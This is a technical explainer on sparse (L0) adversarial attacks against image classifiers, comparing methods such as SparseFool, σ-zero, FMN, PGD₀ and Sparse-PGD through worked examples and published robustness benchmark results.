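Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It first allows changes to every pixel and runs their L2 attack to find an adversarial example. For each pixel, it multiplies the size of the change by the gradient at the altered image, which estimates how much that change contributes. It then excludes the pixel with the smallest contribution and reruns the L2 attack on the rest, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last successful example.

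Removing pixels can keep combinations that JSMA would miss. Suppose the L2 attack on the four-input example finds an error with all four inputs set to 1. The estimated contributions are 2 for x₁ and x₂, 0.4 for x₃ and 0.3 for x₄. The attack removes x₄, then x₃, and ends with the correct pair, x₁ and x₂. But the L2 attack has to find that error first, and the gradient at the starting point would not lead it there. Carlini and Wagner run their L2 attack from several random starting points to reduce the risk of missing such an error.

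They describe the result as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that the attack can't remove another pixel but that a smaller set may exist elsewhere. This can happen even with a linear classifier. Suppose the score is 1.9 and the attacker can use three inputs:

- P has a weight of 2 and can move by 1, so it can lower the score by 2.
- Q and R each have a weight of 3 and can move by 0.5, so each can lower the score by 1.5.

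Changing P alone is enough, but the smallest L2 perturbation spreads the change in proportion to the weights, so P contributes about 0.35 and Q and R about 0.78 each. The attack removes P first. It must then change both Q and R, so it ends with two changes when one would have been enough.

Despite this weakness, the attack was a large improvement. On ImageNet it succeeded on every image, changing an average of 48 of about 89,000 pixels when any wrong label counted as success and 410 when the target class was random. But it was slow because it reruns an L2 attack after each removal. On the smaller datasets, it took 2 to 10 times as long as Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of JSMA.

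### SparseFool treats the boundary as flat

To find a faster method, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) relied in *SparseFool* on earlier findings that the decision boundary, the surface where a network's label changes, is nearly flat close to a typical image. If the boundary were exactly flat, the problem would be linear.

SparseFool first runs DeepFool, a fast L2 attack, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. It then approximates the boundary with a flat surface through that point. It changes the input value with the largest weight in the surface's equation until the image reaches the surface. If that value reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the one with the next largest weight. Because the real boundary curves, the model may still classify the altered image correctly, in which case SparseFool repeats the process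 from that image. It can also aim slightly beyond the boundary, which makes it faster and more likely to succeed but changes more pixels.

Respecting the limits on pixel values was essential. Modas and colleagues first tried a simpler L1 version of DeepFool that ignored these limits. It fooled one ImageNet model on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the new values were outside the valid range, and when they were clipped to fit, the success rate fell to 13%.

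They compared SparseFool with JSMA and with the "one-pixel attack", an evolutionary search that they let use one more pixel each time it failed:

| | Median share of pixels changed, MNIST | Median share of pixels changed, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Time per image, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 1.66% | 1.27% | 0.69 s |
| JSMA | 4.85% | 3.91% | 8.73 s |
| One-pixel attack | 9.43% | 0.20% | 167.4 s |

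On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed about 13 pixels and the one-pixel attack changed about 2, although the one-pixel figures come from only 100 images. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is "often suboptimal" and say they gave up some sparsity for speed. On ImageNet, where the other two attacks were too slow to run, SparseFool changed about 0.2% of the pixels and took about seven seconds per image.

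Part of the loss comes from the curved boundary, but SparseFool can also miss the smallest set of changes when the boundary is flat. In the five-input example, it would change A and D, which have the largest weights, and then B. That makes three changes when two would be enough, because SparseFool minimises the L1 norm and not the number of changes.

### Why L1 attacks are not a substitute

The L1 norm is the usual convex replacement for L0. Mathematicians have proved that for linear problems meeting certain conditions, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest. The five-input example shows how pixel limits can prevent this. The attack with the smallest L1 norm moves A and D by 0.1 each and B by 0.8, a total of 1.0. Among attacks that change only two inputs, the smallest moves B by 0.9 and C by 0.3, a total of 1.2. Minimising L1 therefore gives an attack that changes three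 inputs, although changing two is enough.

Making the L0 constraint convex creates another gap. *SAIF* (2022) multiplies a perturbation by a mask whose entries set how much of each change to keep. Ideally the mask would have at most k non-zero entries, but SAIF allows any mask in the convex hull of those masks, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This set includes their averages. If k is 20 and the image has 1,024 greyscale pixels, the average of all the masks that select exactly 20 pixels has the value 20/1,024, or about 0.02, at every pixel. The relaxed problem therefore allows a faint change to the whole image, which an L0 budget is meant to rule out.

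L1 attacks also often work better when they are less sparse. The steepest direction for an L1 budget changes only one value. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced an L1 attack called SLIDE, which changes more values in each step, and found that it clearly beat the standard method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein then trained a model against a version of SLIDE that always changed 1% of the values per step. The model resisted SLIDE but had no robustness to their own L1 attack, which varies the number of values it changes. Zhong and Liu cite later work in which the L1 version of AutoAttack fooled models with non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE could not find.

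In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) measured how sparse adversarial perturbations are under ℓp norms with p from 1 to 2. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets. For each norm, they chose a budget that cut the model's accuracy to a third of its clean value, to make the attacks about equally effective. They scored sparsity by how strongly the total change was concentrated in a few values, so tiny changes elsewhere counted for little.

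The scores had a peak near p = 1.3, and for adversarially trained models this was the highest point of the whole range. If L1 were the best way to achieve sparsity, the scores should have been highest at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues also counted every non-zero change, as the L0 norm does. By this measure, attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels, and almost all of them on adversarially trained models.

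The peak at 1.3 may be due more to the attacks than to the norms. Duhme and colleagues used Croce and Hein's L1 attack at p = 1 but a different algorithm for every higher value, and they think this switch is the main reason for the peak. In most cases, the L1 attack changed more pixels than the other algorithm did at p = 1.01, although the paper states the opposite in one place. These pixel counts are more relevant here than the peak because they show that an L1 budget does not keep an attack sparse.

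Duhme and colleagues go further and conclude that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks, because successful attacks on those models changed most of the image. Their experiments don't establish this, since the attacks they used weren't designed to keep the number of changed pixels low. A dedicated L0 attack might have fooled the same models by changing far fewer pixels.

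An attacker also can't rely on running an L1-based method and keeping the k largest changes. Zhong and Liu report that SparseFool, which does not cap the number of pixels it changes, succeeds far less often when they cut its perturbations to a fixed L0 budget.

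## How does σ-zero look for the fewest changes?

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, can both add pixels to the set it changes and remove them, whereas JSMA only adds them and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack only removes them. At every step, σ-zero lets all the input values change and then cancels the changes that are still small. A value whose change is cancelled at one step can change again at the next.

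σ-zero is a white-box, minimum-norm attack, and it counts channel values, not pixels.

### A loss and a count with usable slopes

Because the L0 norm has no useful gradient, σ-zero minimises a substitute:

L(x + δ, y) + ℓ̂₀(δ)/n, subject to every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Here n is the number of input values, ℓ̂₀ is a smooth approximation of the L0 norm, and L is a loss with two parts:

L = max(score of correct class − best score among the others, 0) + (1 if the label is still correct, 0 if not)

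If the correct class scores 10 and the runner-up scores 8, the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. If the attack narrows the gap to 0.1, the loss is 1.1. When the runner-up overtakes the correct class, the loss drops to 0. The loss is therefore at least 1 as long as the model is right.

The smooth count divided by n is always below 1. So any perturbation that fools the model has a total below 1, however many values it changes, and any that fails has a total of at least 1. Minimizing the total therefore favors any success over any failure. σ-zero doesn't need to search for a good loss weight for each image, unlike Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which adds the size of the perturbation to a weighted loss.

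The extra 1 only prevents a false success when two scores tie. Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero everywhere, so it doesn't affect the direction of the attack. While the model is right, the gradient of the first part of the loss pushes towards an error. Once the model is wrong, that part is flat at zero, so only the smooth count has a gradient, and the attack tries to make the perturbation sparser. If this brings back the correct label, the push towards an error resumes.

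The smooth count is

ℓ̂₀(δ) = δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number, 0.001 by default. A large change adds almost 1 to the total and an unchanged value adds 0. A change of √σ, about 0.032, adds exactly one half. The smaller σ is, the closer the total comes to the true count.

Suppose a perturbation changes four values, by 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001:

| Change | Adds to the L0 norm | Adds to the smooth count | Slope of the smooth count | After a threshold of 0.3 |
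|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | about 2.0 | | 1 change left |

The smooth count is about 2.0, half the true count, because the two smallest changes add almost nothing to it. Its slope is also a problem. Shrinking the change of 0.01 lowers the count quickly, but the slope falls back towards zero as a change approaches zero, and even a change of 0.0001 still adds 1 to the L0 norm.

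σ-zero deals with this by setting every change below a threshold τ to zero. With the initial threshold of 0.3, only the change of 0.5 survives, and the smooth count and the true count now agree at about 1. The threshold takes no account of whether the smaller changes were helping, so removing them may restore the correct label. The next gradient steps then have to make up the loss.

### The loop, step by step

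The attack starts with no changes and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Subtract the step size η times this gradient from δ, then clip every value of x + δ to between 0 and 1.
4. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η.
6. If the model is now wrong, raise τ by t × η. If it is still right, lower τ by the same amount.
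7. If the model is wrong and δ has fewer non-zero entries than the best solution so far, save δ.

At the end, the attack returns the saved solution, or reports failure if it never found one. By default, η starts at 1, τ starts at 0.3, and t is 0.01. In their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps and used the same settings on every model.

Because of the division in step 2, a step size η of 1 is large enough on every model to move the most influential value across the whole range from 0 to 1. The step size then falls along a cosine curve, slowly at first, so the search begins with large jumps and ends with fine adjustments. The threshold moves by at most 0.01 per step, and by less as η shrinks.

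The five-input linear classifier from the previous section shows why the order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Its score starts at 3.3, and the best attack changes B and C. Treating the score as the gap in the loss, σ-zero's first step is:

| Input | Weight | Move before clipping | After clipping | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | −2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
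| D | −4 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Clipping limits A and D to the small amounts they can move, and the threshold then removes those changes. The score falls to 0.7, which is still positive, so the attack lowers the threshold to 0.29. The second step moves B and C to their limits, which lowers the score to −1.0. σ-zero finds the best pair in two steps, while SparseFool would change three inputs.

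In the third step, only the smooth count has a gradient. The step size is still close to 1, so both changes shrink below the threshold and the attack returns to the original image. This does no harm, because the attack has already saved the two-change solution. On a real network, such large steps would make it hard to trim a perturbation one value at a time, which the smaller steps later in the run make possible.

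### What each part contributes

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack on two CIFAR-10 models. (They label the models C10 and C5, but the full attack's results match those they give elsewhere for C3 and C4, two models trained to resist L1 perturbations.) Every version eventually fooled the models on all images, but the number of changes differed enormously:

| Version of the attack | Median values changed, first model | Median values changed, second model |
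|---|---|---|
| Full σ-zero | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold never adjusted | 32 | 21 |
| Gradient not normalised | 65 | 46 |
| Neither normalisation nor adjustment | 505 | 144 |
| Smooth count and normalisation, no threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |
| Smooth count alone | 3,004 | 3,064 |

The threshold makes the result sparse. Without it, the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 values, most of them slightly, as the slopes in the four-value example would suggest.

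With normalisation on, adjusting the threshold τ made almost no difference, so the figures from Cinà and colleagues don't quite support their claim that all of these parts are essential. Adjusting τ probably helps because nobody then has to choose it carefully. In a separate test on two other models, with 1,000 images each, Cinà and colleagues varied the initial threshold from 0 to 0.5 and σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. The median stayed between 12 and 14 on the CIFAR-10 model and between 5 and 7 on the ImageNet model.

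The ablation shows that the smooth count is not enough on its own. But every version tested includes the smooth count, so the ablation doesn't show how much it adds to a normalised gradient step followed by a threshold. The results hardly depended on σ, which suggests that the exact shape of the smooth count matters little, at least on those models.

In the published paper's appendix, σ-zero's default settings failed on two CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu had trained for L0 robustness. σ-zero needed a median of 144 changed values on one model and 187 on the other, while the older attack FMN needed only 32 and 26. Raising σ to 1 and lowering the initial threshold to 0.1 reduced σ-zero's medians to 27 and 22. These changes also lowered the first model's measured robust accuracy at a budget of 24 values from about 88% to 55%.

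Raising σ may help because it shrinks the changes more evenly. At σ = 0.001, the smooth count's slope is about 36 times steeper for a change of 0.3 than for a change of 1, so the attack shrinks mainly the smallest of the changes that survive the threshold. At σ = 1, the two slopes are almost equal. But both settings changed at once, so it's unclear which one mattered. An L0 leaderboard would consist largely of models like these, so σ-zero can't yet serve as a tuning-free test.

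### How the rival attacks work

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, an attack that adjusts its budget as it runs. At each step, FMN moves along the gradient, keeps only as many of the largest changes as the current budget allows, and clips the result to the valid range. If the model misclassifies the result, FMN shrinks the budget by a small percentage; otherwise, it enlarges it. The budget swings around the smallest value at which the attack succeeds, and the swings get smaller over time.

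Each step takes little compute, but FMN uses much the same method for every norm, which causes a problem for L0. The published algorithm picks the largest changes before clipping them. On the five-input classifier, A and D would always rank above C because of their larger weights, even though those two inputs can barely change. FMN would therefore change A, B and D, one input more than necessary.

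**Brendel-Bethge.** *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that starts from an input the model already misclassifies, whereas most attacks start at the original image and look for an error. The starting input may look nothing like the original. The attack first searches along the line between the two images for the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. At each step it treats the boundary as flat nearby and solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that brings the image as close as possible to the original in the chosen norm. The new image must stay on the boundary, within the valid pixel range and within a limited distance of the current image.

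Gradients are often more reliable close to the boundary, which helps against models that mask their gradients elsewhere. On a CIFAR-10 model trained for L∞ robustness, the L0 version changed a median of about 7 values per image (0.23%), while JSMA changed about 107 (3.5%). Brendel and colleagues tried many settings for each attack and kept the best result for each image.

The attack's drawbacks are its starting point and the computation each step requires. When Cinà and colleagues ran it with its default starting procedure, it often stopped before taking a step. On C1, a CIFAR-10 model trained for L∞ robustness, its success rate was 14.7%, though the model misclassified about 10% of the images without any attack. They therefore also ran a version called BBadv, which starts from a misclassified image in the dataset. BBadv succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but was much slower than σ-zero.

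The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) adds random noise to selected input values and looks for a set of values that causes an error with as little change as possible. The noise is "folded", meaning that it follows a bell curve with the negative half flipped to positive. According to Cinà and colleagues, exploring the possible combinations takes a lot of memory, so the attack is hard to use on large images.

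Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) replaces the L0 norm with a measure that is easier to minimize, such as the sum of the square roots of the changes. Like the L1 norm, this measure falls as small changes shrink, but it is closer than L1 to a count of the changes. Cinà and colleagues point out that PDPGD doesn't set the smallest changes exactly to zero, so it tends to leave more non-zero entries than necessary. σ-zero would have the same problem without its threshold.

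The Elastic-Net attack (EAD) adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Like the L1 attacks in the previous section, it tends to make many small changes, and L0 counts each of them the same as a large one. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, EAD also has to search for a good weight between the loss and the size of the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues say this is why it needs so many queries to the model.

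### Fewest changes in practice

For their main comparison, Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 from ImageNet. They attacked two MNIST models, ten CIFAR-10 models and six ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist some kind of attack. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 steps with the default settings from its code library and could change every channel value independently.

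The table shows results for three models. C1 was trained for L∞ robustness, C3 is Croce and Hein's L1 model, and I4 is an ImageNet model trained for L∞ robustness.

| Attack | Median values changed, C1 | Median values changed, C3 | Median values changed, I4 | Seconds per image, C1 | Seconds per image, I4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 23 | 0.73 | 5.7 |
| BBadv | 16 | 34 | 31 | 4.68 | 178 |
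| FMN | 26 | 52 | 58 | 0.59 | 4.3 |
| VFGA | 24 | 51 | 66 | 0.59 | 34 |
| PDPGD | 63 | 75 | not run | 0.64 | not run |
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 572 | 1.92 | 11.4 |

σ-zero had the lowest median on 16 of the 18 models. On the other two, both for ImageNet, every attack had a median of zero, presumably because the models already misclassified at least half of the images. Medians can't separate the attacks there.

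BBadv came closest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on C3 the difference was only two values. It did far worse on one of the MNIST models, where its median was 89 and σ-zero's was 9. Its main weakness is its running time, which was between 178 and 232 seconds per image on the four ImageNet models in the main results, compared with between 1.2 and 5.7 for σ-zero. These results show that solving BBadv's optimisation problem at each step adds considerably to the running time of L0 attacks on ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues had written that it adds little, which may be true for the sizes and norms they had in mind.

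The attacks differed less in memory use, except for VFGA. On C1, VFGA used 11.7 gigabytes of graphics memory and σ-zero used 1.5. On ImageNet, VFGA needed more than the 40 gigabytes available, so Cinà and colleagues reran it on smaller batches of images, which slowed it down. σ-zero used slightly more memory than FMN, with 3.2 gigabytes against 3.0 on I4.

The gap between σ-zero and FMN comes partly from FMN's settings. Pintor and colleagues had attacked the model that Cinà and colleagues call C1, using 1,000 test images. When they ran FMN a dozen times per image with different settings and starting points and kept the best result, its median was 11, the same as σ-zero's. With the best single setting for the whole dataset, FMN's median was 17. The table's figure of 26 comes from the library's default settings. On this model, σ-zero's advantage is therefore that it needs only one run to reach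 the median that FMN reaches in a dozen. *HO-FMN* (2024) presents an automatic way to tune FMN that might narrow the gap, but describes it only for L1, L2 and L∞, not L0.

With only 100 steps, σ-zero still fooled every model on every image, while FMN's success rate on C3 fell to 44% even with no limit on the number of changes. But σ-zero needs a longer run to be more precise than BBadv, which found smaller perturbations at 100 steps on five of the ten CIFAR-10 models. On C3, BBadv's median was 37 changes and σ-zero's was 43, although BBadv took about ten times as long.

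AttackBench also ranked σ-zero well ahead of the other L0 attacks. The benchmark covers other models, but three of its authors also worked on σ-zero, so it isn't an independent check.

### Where the search can fail

σ-zero is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and on the four-input classifier from the previous section it finds none. An attacker has to change x₁ and x₂ together, but both have a gradient of zero at the original image. σ-zero changes x₃ and x₄ instead and stops making progress when both reach their limits, with a score of 0.3. The gradients of x₁ and x₂ are still zero, so more steps won't help, and the attack reports failure although two changes would be enough. Brendel-Bethge starts from an input that already causes an error, so it could begin with x₁ and x₂ both changed.

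Real networks rarely have gradients of exactly zero, and σ-zero's success rate with an unlimited budget was 100% on all the models in the main comparison. However, its own results show that it often changes more values than necessary. On C1, running it for 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 raised the share of images it broke by changing at most 24 values from 77.1% to 80.9%. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, reached 82.9% with 10,000 queries, so at least 2% of the images had a solution within that limit that σ-zero missed even in the longer run. Cinà and colleagues also note that different attacks find weak spots in different parts of an image, and they recommend using several together.

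Like other white-box attacks, σ-zero can fail against a model that masks its gradients. Cinà and colleagues tested it only as an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success. FMN can also target a chosen label, using a loss that compares that class with the rest. A similar change to σ-zero looks straightforward, but σ-zero's medians would be higher because forcing a particular wrong label usually takes more changes. In Pintor and colleagues' tests on C1, FMN's median rose from 11 to 32 when they required a particular wrong label.

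All of σ-zero's tests used images, but they counted changed values rather than changed pixels. The median of 11 values on C1 could be spread over anywhere from 4 to 11 pixels. The number is probably well above 4, because nothing in the attack encourages it to put changes in the same pixel. A version that penalized the number of changed pixels might find a different solution.

### Similar attacks since 2024

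*Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2024) describes an attack called ASLO whose smooth count is nearly identical to σ-zero's. Each change adds δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ²) to ASLO's count, and the only difference in σ-zero's is that σ is not squared. ASLO with σ ≈ 0.032 would therefore give the same count as σ-zero with σ = 0.001 for any perturbation.

σ-zero keeps σ fixed in this count and adjusts a threshold, while ASLO has no threshold and adjusts σ. ASLO lowers σ when the attack is improving, which makes the count stricter, and raises it otherwise. ASLO also needs a weight to balance the loss against the count. Liu and colleagues fixed this weight at 0.00001 after preliminary experiments.

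Without a threshold, ASLO probably leaves many small changes, as σ-zero did in the ablation. Liu and colleagues explain that ASLO produces values close to zero rather than exactly zero, so they count the changes smaller than one millionth instead of reporting an exact L0 norm. By this measure, ASLO was sometimes slightly less sparse than an ordinary L1 penalty. Its results can't be compared directly with σ-zero's medians, but they extend the idea beyond images, because the tests used the UCR archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets from fields such as healthcare and finance.

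*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a different smooth count, taken from earlier work, in which each change δᵢ adds 1 − exp(−δᵢ²/(2σ²)). With σ = 0.032, the four-value example gives a total of about 2.04, almost the same as σ-zero's. The framework can also group input values before counting. If each group held the three channels of one pixel, the total would approximate the number of changed pixels, a count that σ-zero lacks.

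*A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) treats sparse attacks as one application of a general method for L0 problems. On 100 MNIST images and one small network, the better of its two versions changed an average of about 11 pixels and the other about 29. A standard method that takes gradient steps and sets small values to zero changed about 17. σ-zero changed a median of 16 and 9 pixels on MNIST, but the models were different and had been hardened against attack, so these figures don't show which method is stronger.

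## How do gradient attacks work within a fixed pixel budget?

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack. For a fixed-budget attack, PGD is the natural starting point, since it already works this way for L∞ and L2.

### PGD₀ keeps the k most useful changes

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to an L0 budget. Each step of their attack, PGD₀, has three parts:

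1. Divide the gradient of the loss by the sum of its absolute entries, multiply it by a step size η, and add the result to the current image. This usually moves every pixel.
2. Clip every value to between 0 and 1.
3. Compute a "gain" for each pixel, keep the k pixels with the largest gains, and return all the others to their original values.

A pixel's gain measures how much closer, in squared distance, the image gets to the unclipped result of the gradient step if the attack changes that pixel instead of keeping its original value. If a grey pixel's total change from the original image is D before clipping and d after it, its gain is D² − (D − d)². For a colour pixel, the attack adds up the gains of the three channels, so PGD₀ counts pixels rather than channel values.

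Because the gain takes clipping into account, PGD₀ can solve the five-input linear classifier from earlier, where the best attack with k = 2 changes B and C. With η = 15, the unclipped moves are as large as the weights. PGD₀ then keeps B and C, and the attack succeeds in one step. With η = 1.5, it fails:

| Input | Largest possible change | Gain at η = 15 | Gain at η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
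| B | 0.9 | 4.59 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At the smaller step size, PGD₀ keeps A and B throughout. C would need four steps to reach its full change of 0.8, but PGD₀ returns C to its original value after every step. C's gain is therefore 0.04 each time, while A's rises to 0.11 and B's keeps growing. The score stops at 0.1, just short of an error.

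Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, analysed the same kind of method for general smooth functions, without limits on the values. They showed that it can get stuck wherever the gradient is zero for the entries it has kept and one step would move each other entry by no more than the size of the smallest kept entry. In an attack, once a pixel has gone from black to white, another pixel may therefore need to move across the whole range in a single step to replace it.

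Larger steps leave fewer places to get stuck, which helps explain why researchers use huge step sizes. Zhong and Liu set the step size η to about 471, and *Sparse-RS* (2020), a paper on a random-search attack, used PGD₀ with η equal to half the number of input values, or 1,536 on CIFAR-10. These settings move each value by an average of 0.15 and 0.5 per step, respectively, before clipping. But a gradient is a poor guide to such large moves.

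In Croce and Hein's own tests, PGD₀ took 20 steps from each of 10 random starting points. It beat SparseFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was the best attack they tested at budgets of four or more pixels. It did worse than SparseFool on larger images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where it fooled the model on 39.3% of images by changing up to 100 pixels, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

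### Separating values from positions

In PGD₀, the size of a pixel's change determines both its new value and whether it stays in the perturbation. A pixel outside the perturbation has a change of zero, so the attack keeps no record of how promising it looked in earlier steps. Later attacks store the two choices separately:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p is a table with a proposed change for every value in the image, m is a mask with a 1 at each position to change and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

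*SAIF* uses this split but was not the first to do so. It cites SAPF, a 2020 attack that also factorises the perturbation. *AutoAdversary* (2022) also multiplies the changes by a mask, whose values are close to 0 or 1. It has no fixed pixel budget. Instead, it adds an L1 penalty on the mask to the loss and strengthens the penalty when the mask is not sparse enough.

SAIF updates both tables with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method for optimising within a convex set. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which corner of the set is best, then moves part of the way there. For p, that corner has every change at its limit, in the direction given by the gradient. For the mask, it has a 1 at the k entries with the most helpful gradients and 0 everywhere else. At step t, SAIF moves at most 1/√(t + 1) of the way to the corner, halving this fraction until the loss improves.

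Because the set is convex, these moves never leave it, so SAIF needs no projection step. But the set also contains the averaged masks described earlier, which change more than k entries. With k = 2, a move halfway from (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which changes three entries. The moves also shrink. By step 100, the mask can move at most a tenth of the way to a new corner. This may be one reason SAIF gets stuck, as Zhong and Liu found.

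SAIF counts channel values and is usually used to find changes that are both few and small, but it is an ordinary L0 attack when it may change values by any amount. In this setting, *SAIF* reports fooling an undefended ImageNet model on 90% of images by changing 50 values, compared with 3.6% for PGD₀. Zhong and Liu found the opposite on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20 pixels, where PGD₀ was stronger on all 11 models not trained against sparse attacks. The two comparisons used different images, budgets and settings, so neither shows that one algorithm is better in general.

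### Sparse-PGD, step by step

Sparse-PGD first appeared in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (2024), which covers only scattered pixels. It keeps SAIF's split but replaces the Frank-Wolfe updates. Its mask has one entry per pixel, shared by the three colour channels, and behind the mask is a table of continuous scores, written m̃. The attack starts with random values and scores, and repeats these steps:

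1. Run the model on x + p ⊙ m and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
2. Move the values in p by α = 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that every value of x + p stays between 0 and 1.
3. Move the scores in the direction that should raise the loss.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
5. Stop if the model is now wrong. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

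Step 2 is an ordinary L∞ update. At most four such steps take a value from one end of its range to the other.

Step 3 is harder, because the top-k choice in step 4 has no useful slope. A small change to a score usually leaves the mask as it was, and at the point where two scores swap places, the mask jumps. Zhong and Liu get around this by ignoring the top-k choice when they compute the gradient. They pass each score through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and treat the result as if it were the mask:

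gradient for pixel i ≈ (change in p × slope of the loss, summed over the channels) × σ′(m̃ᵢ)

The attack computes the slope of the loss at the real, sparse perturbation, so it approximates only the top-k choice. *Location Matters* (2026), which uses the same kind of mask to protect photographs of faces from AI image generators, calls this a straight-through estimator. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it affects only the gradients, not which pixels the attack selects.

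Finally, the attack rescales the gradient of the scores to an L2 norm of β, which is 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, β is 8, and a typical score moves by about 0.25 per step.

### One mask update on five pixels

Take five grey pixels with k = 2. By the same rule, β is 0.25 × √5, or about 0.56.

| Pixel | Old score | Change in p | Slope of the loss | Change × slope | New score | Mask |
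|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.10 | stays 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 → 1 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | stays 0 |
| E | −1.00 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.84 | stays 0 |

At the start, A and B have the highest scores, so the image contains only their changes. Multiplying a pixel's change by the slope of the loss at that pixel estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched the pixel on. For C, this estimate is 0.80. Multiplying it by the sigmoid's slope at C's old score, 0.24, gives a gradient of 0.192. Dividing by the L2 norm of all five gradients, 0.211, gives 0.91, and multiplying by β gives 0.51. Adding this to C's score raises it from 0.40 to 0.91, above B's score, which has fallen because B's change was lowering the loss.

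If C had started with a score of −0.5, it would not have entered the mask in this step, but it would have kept most of the increase in its score and could have entered a step or two later. PGD₀ would have discarded that increase.

The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the loss changes linearly with a pixel's value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the effect the gradient predicted for changing one more pixel and the actual effect. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even when the prediction was wrong and the step lowers the loss.

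### Projected and unprojected gradients

Zhong and Liu use two versions of step 2. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so it updates only the k selected pixels. In the example, A's change goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and B's from 0.4 to 0.15, while C enters the mask with its old change of −0.8.

The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by σ(m̃) instead, so it updates all five pixels. If C's original value was 0.9, its change goes from −0.8 to its limit of −0.9, and D and E move by 0.25 each. Weighting by σ(m̃) has no effect here because the sigmoid is always positive and the attack uses only the sign of the result, so the two versions update the selected pixels identically and differ only in how they treat the others.

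This difference affects which pixels the attack selects later. Suppose C's random starting change had been +0.1. Multiplying this by C's slope of −1.0 gives −0.1, so C's score would fall even though darkening C would help more than changing any other pixel. The projected version can't change C's value while C is outside the mask. The unprojected version would change it to −0.15 in one step, and C's score would then start to rise if the slope stayed the same.

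On the other hand, the unprojected version keeps adjusting pixels outside the mask, which have no effect on the current image. When a pixel leaves the mask, this version soon overwrites the pixel's value, whereas the projected version keeps it in case the pixel returns. Zhong and Liu describe the projected gradient as better at exploitation (improving on what the attack has found) and the unprojected one as better at exploration, and they recommend running both.

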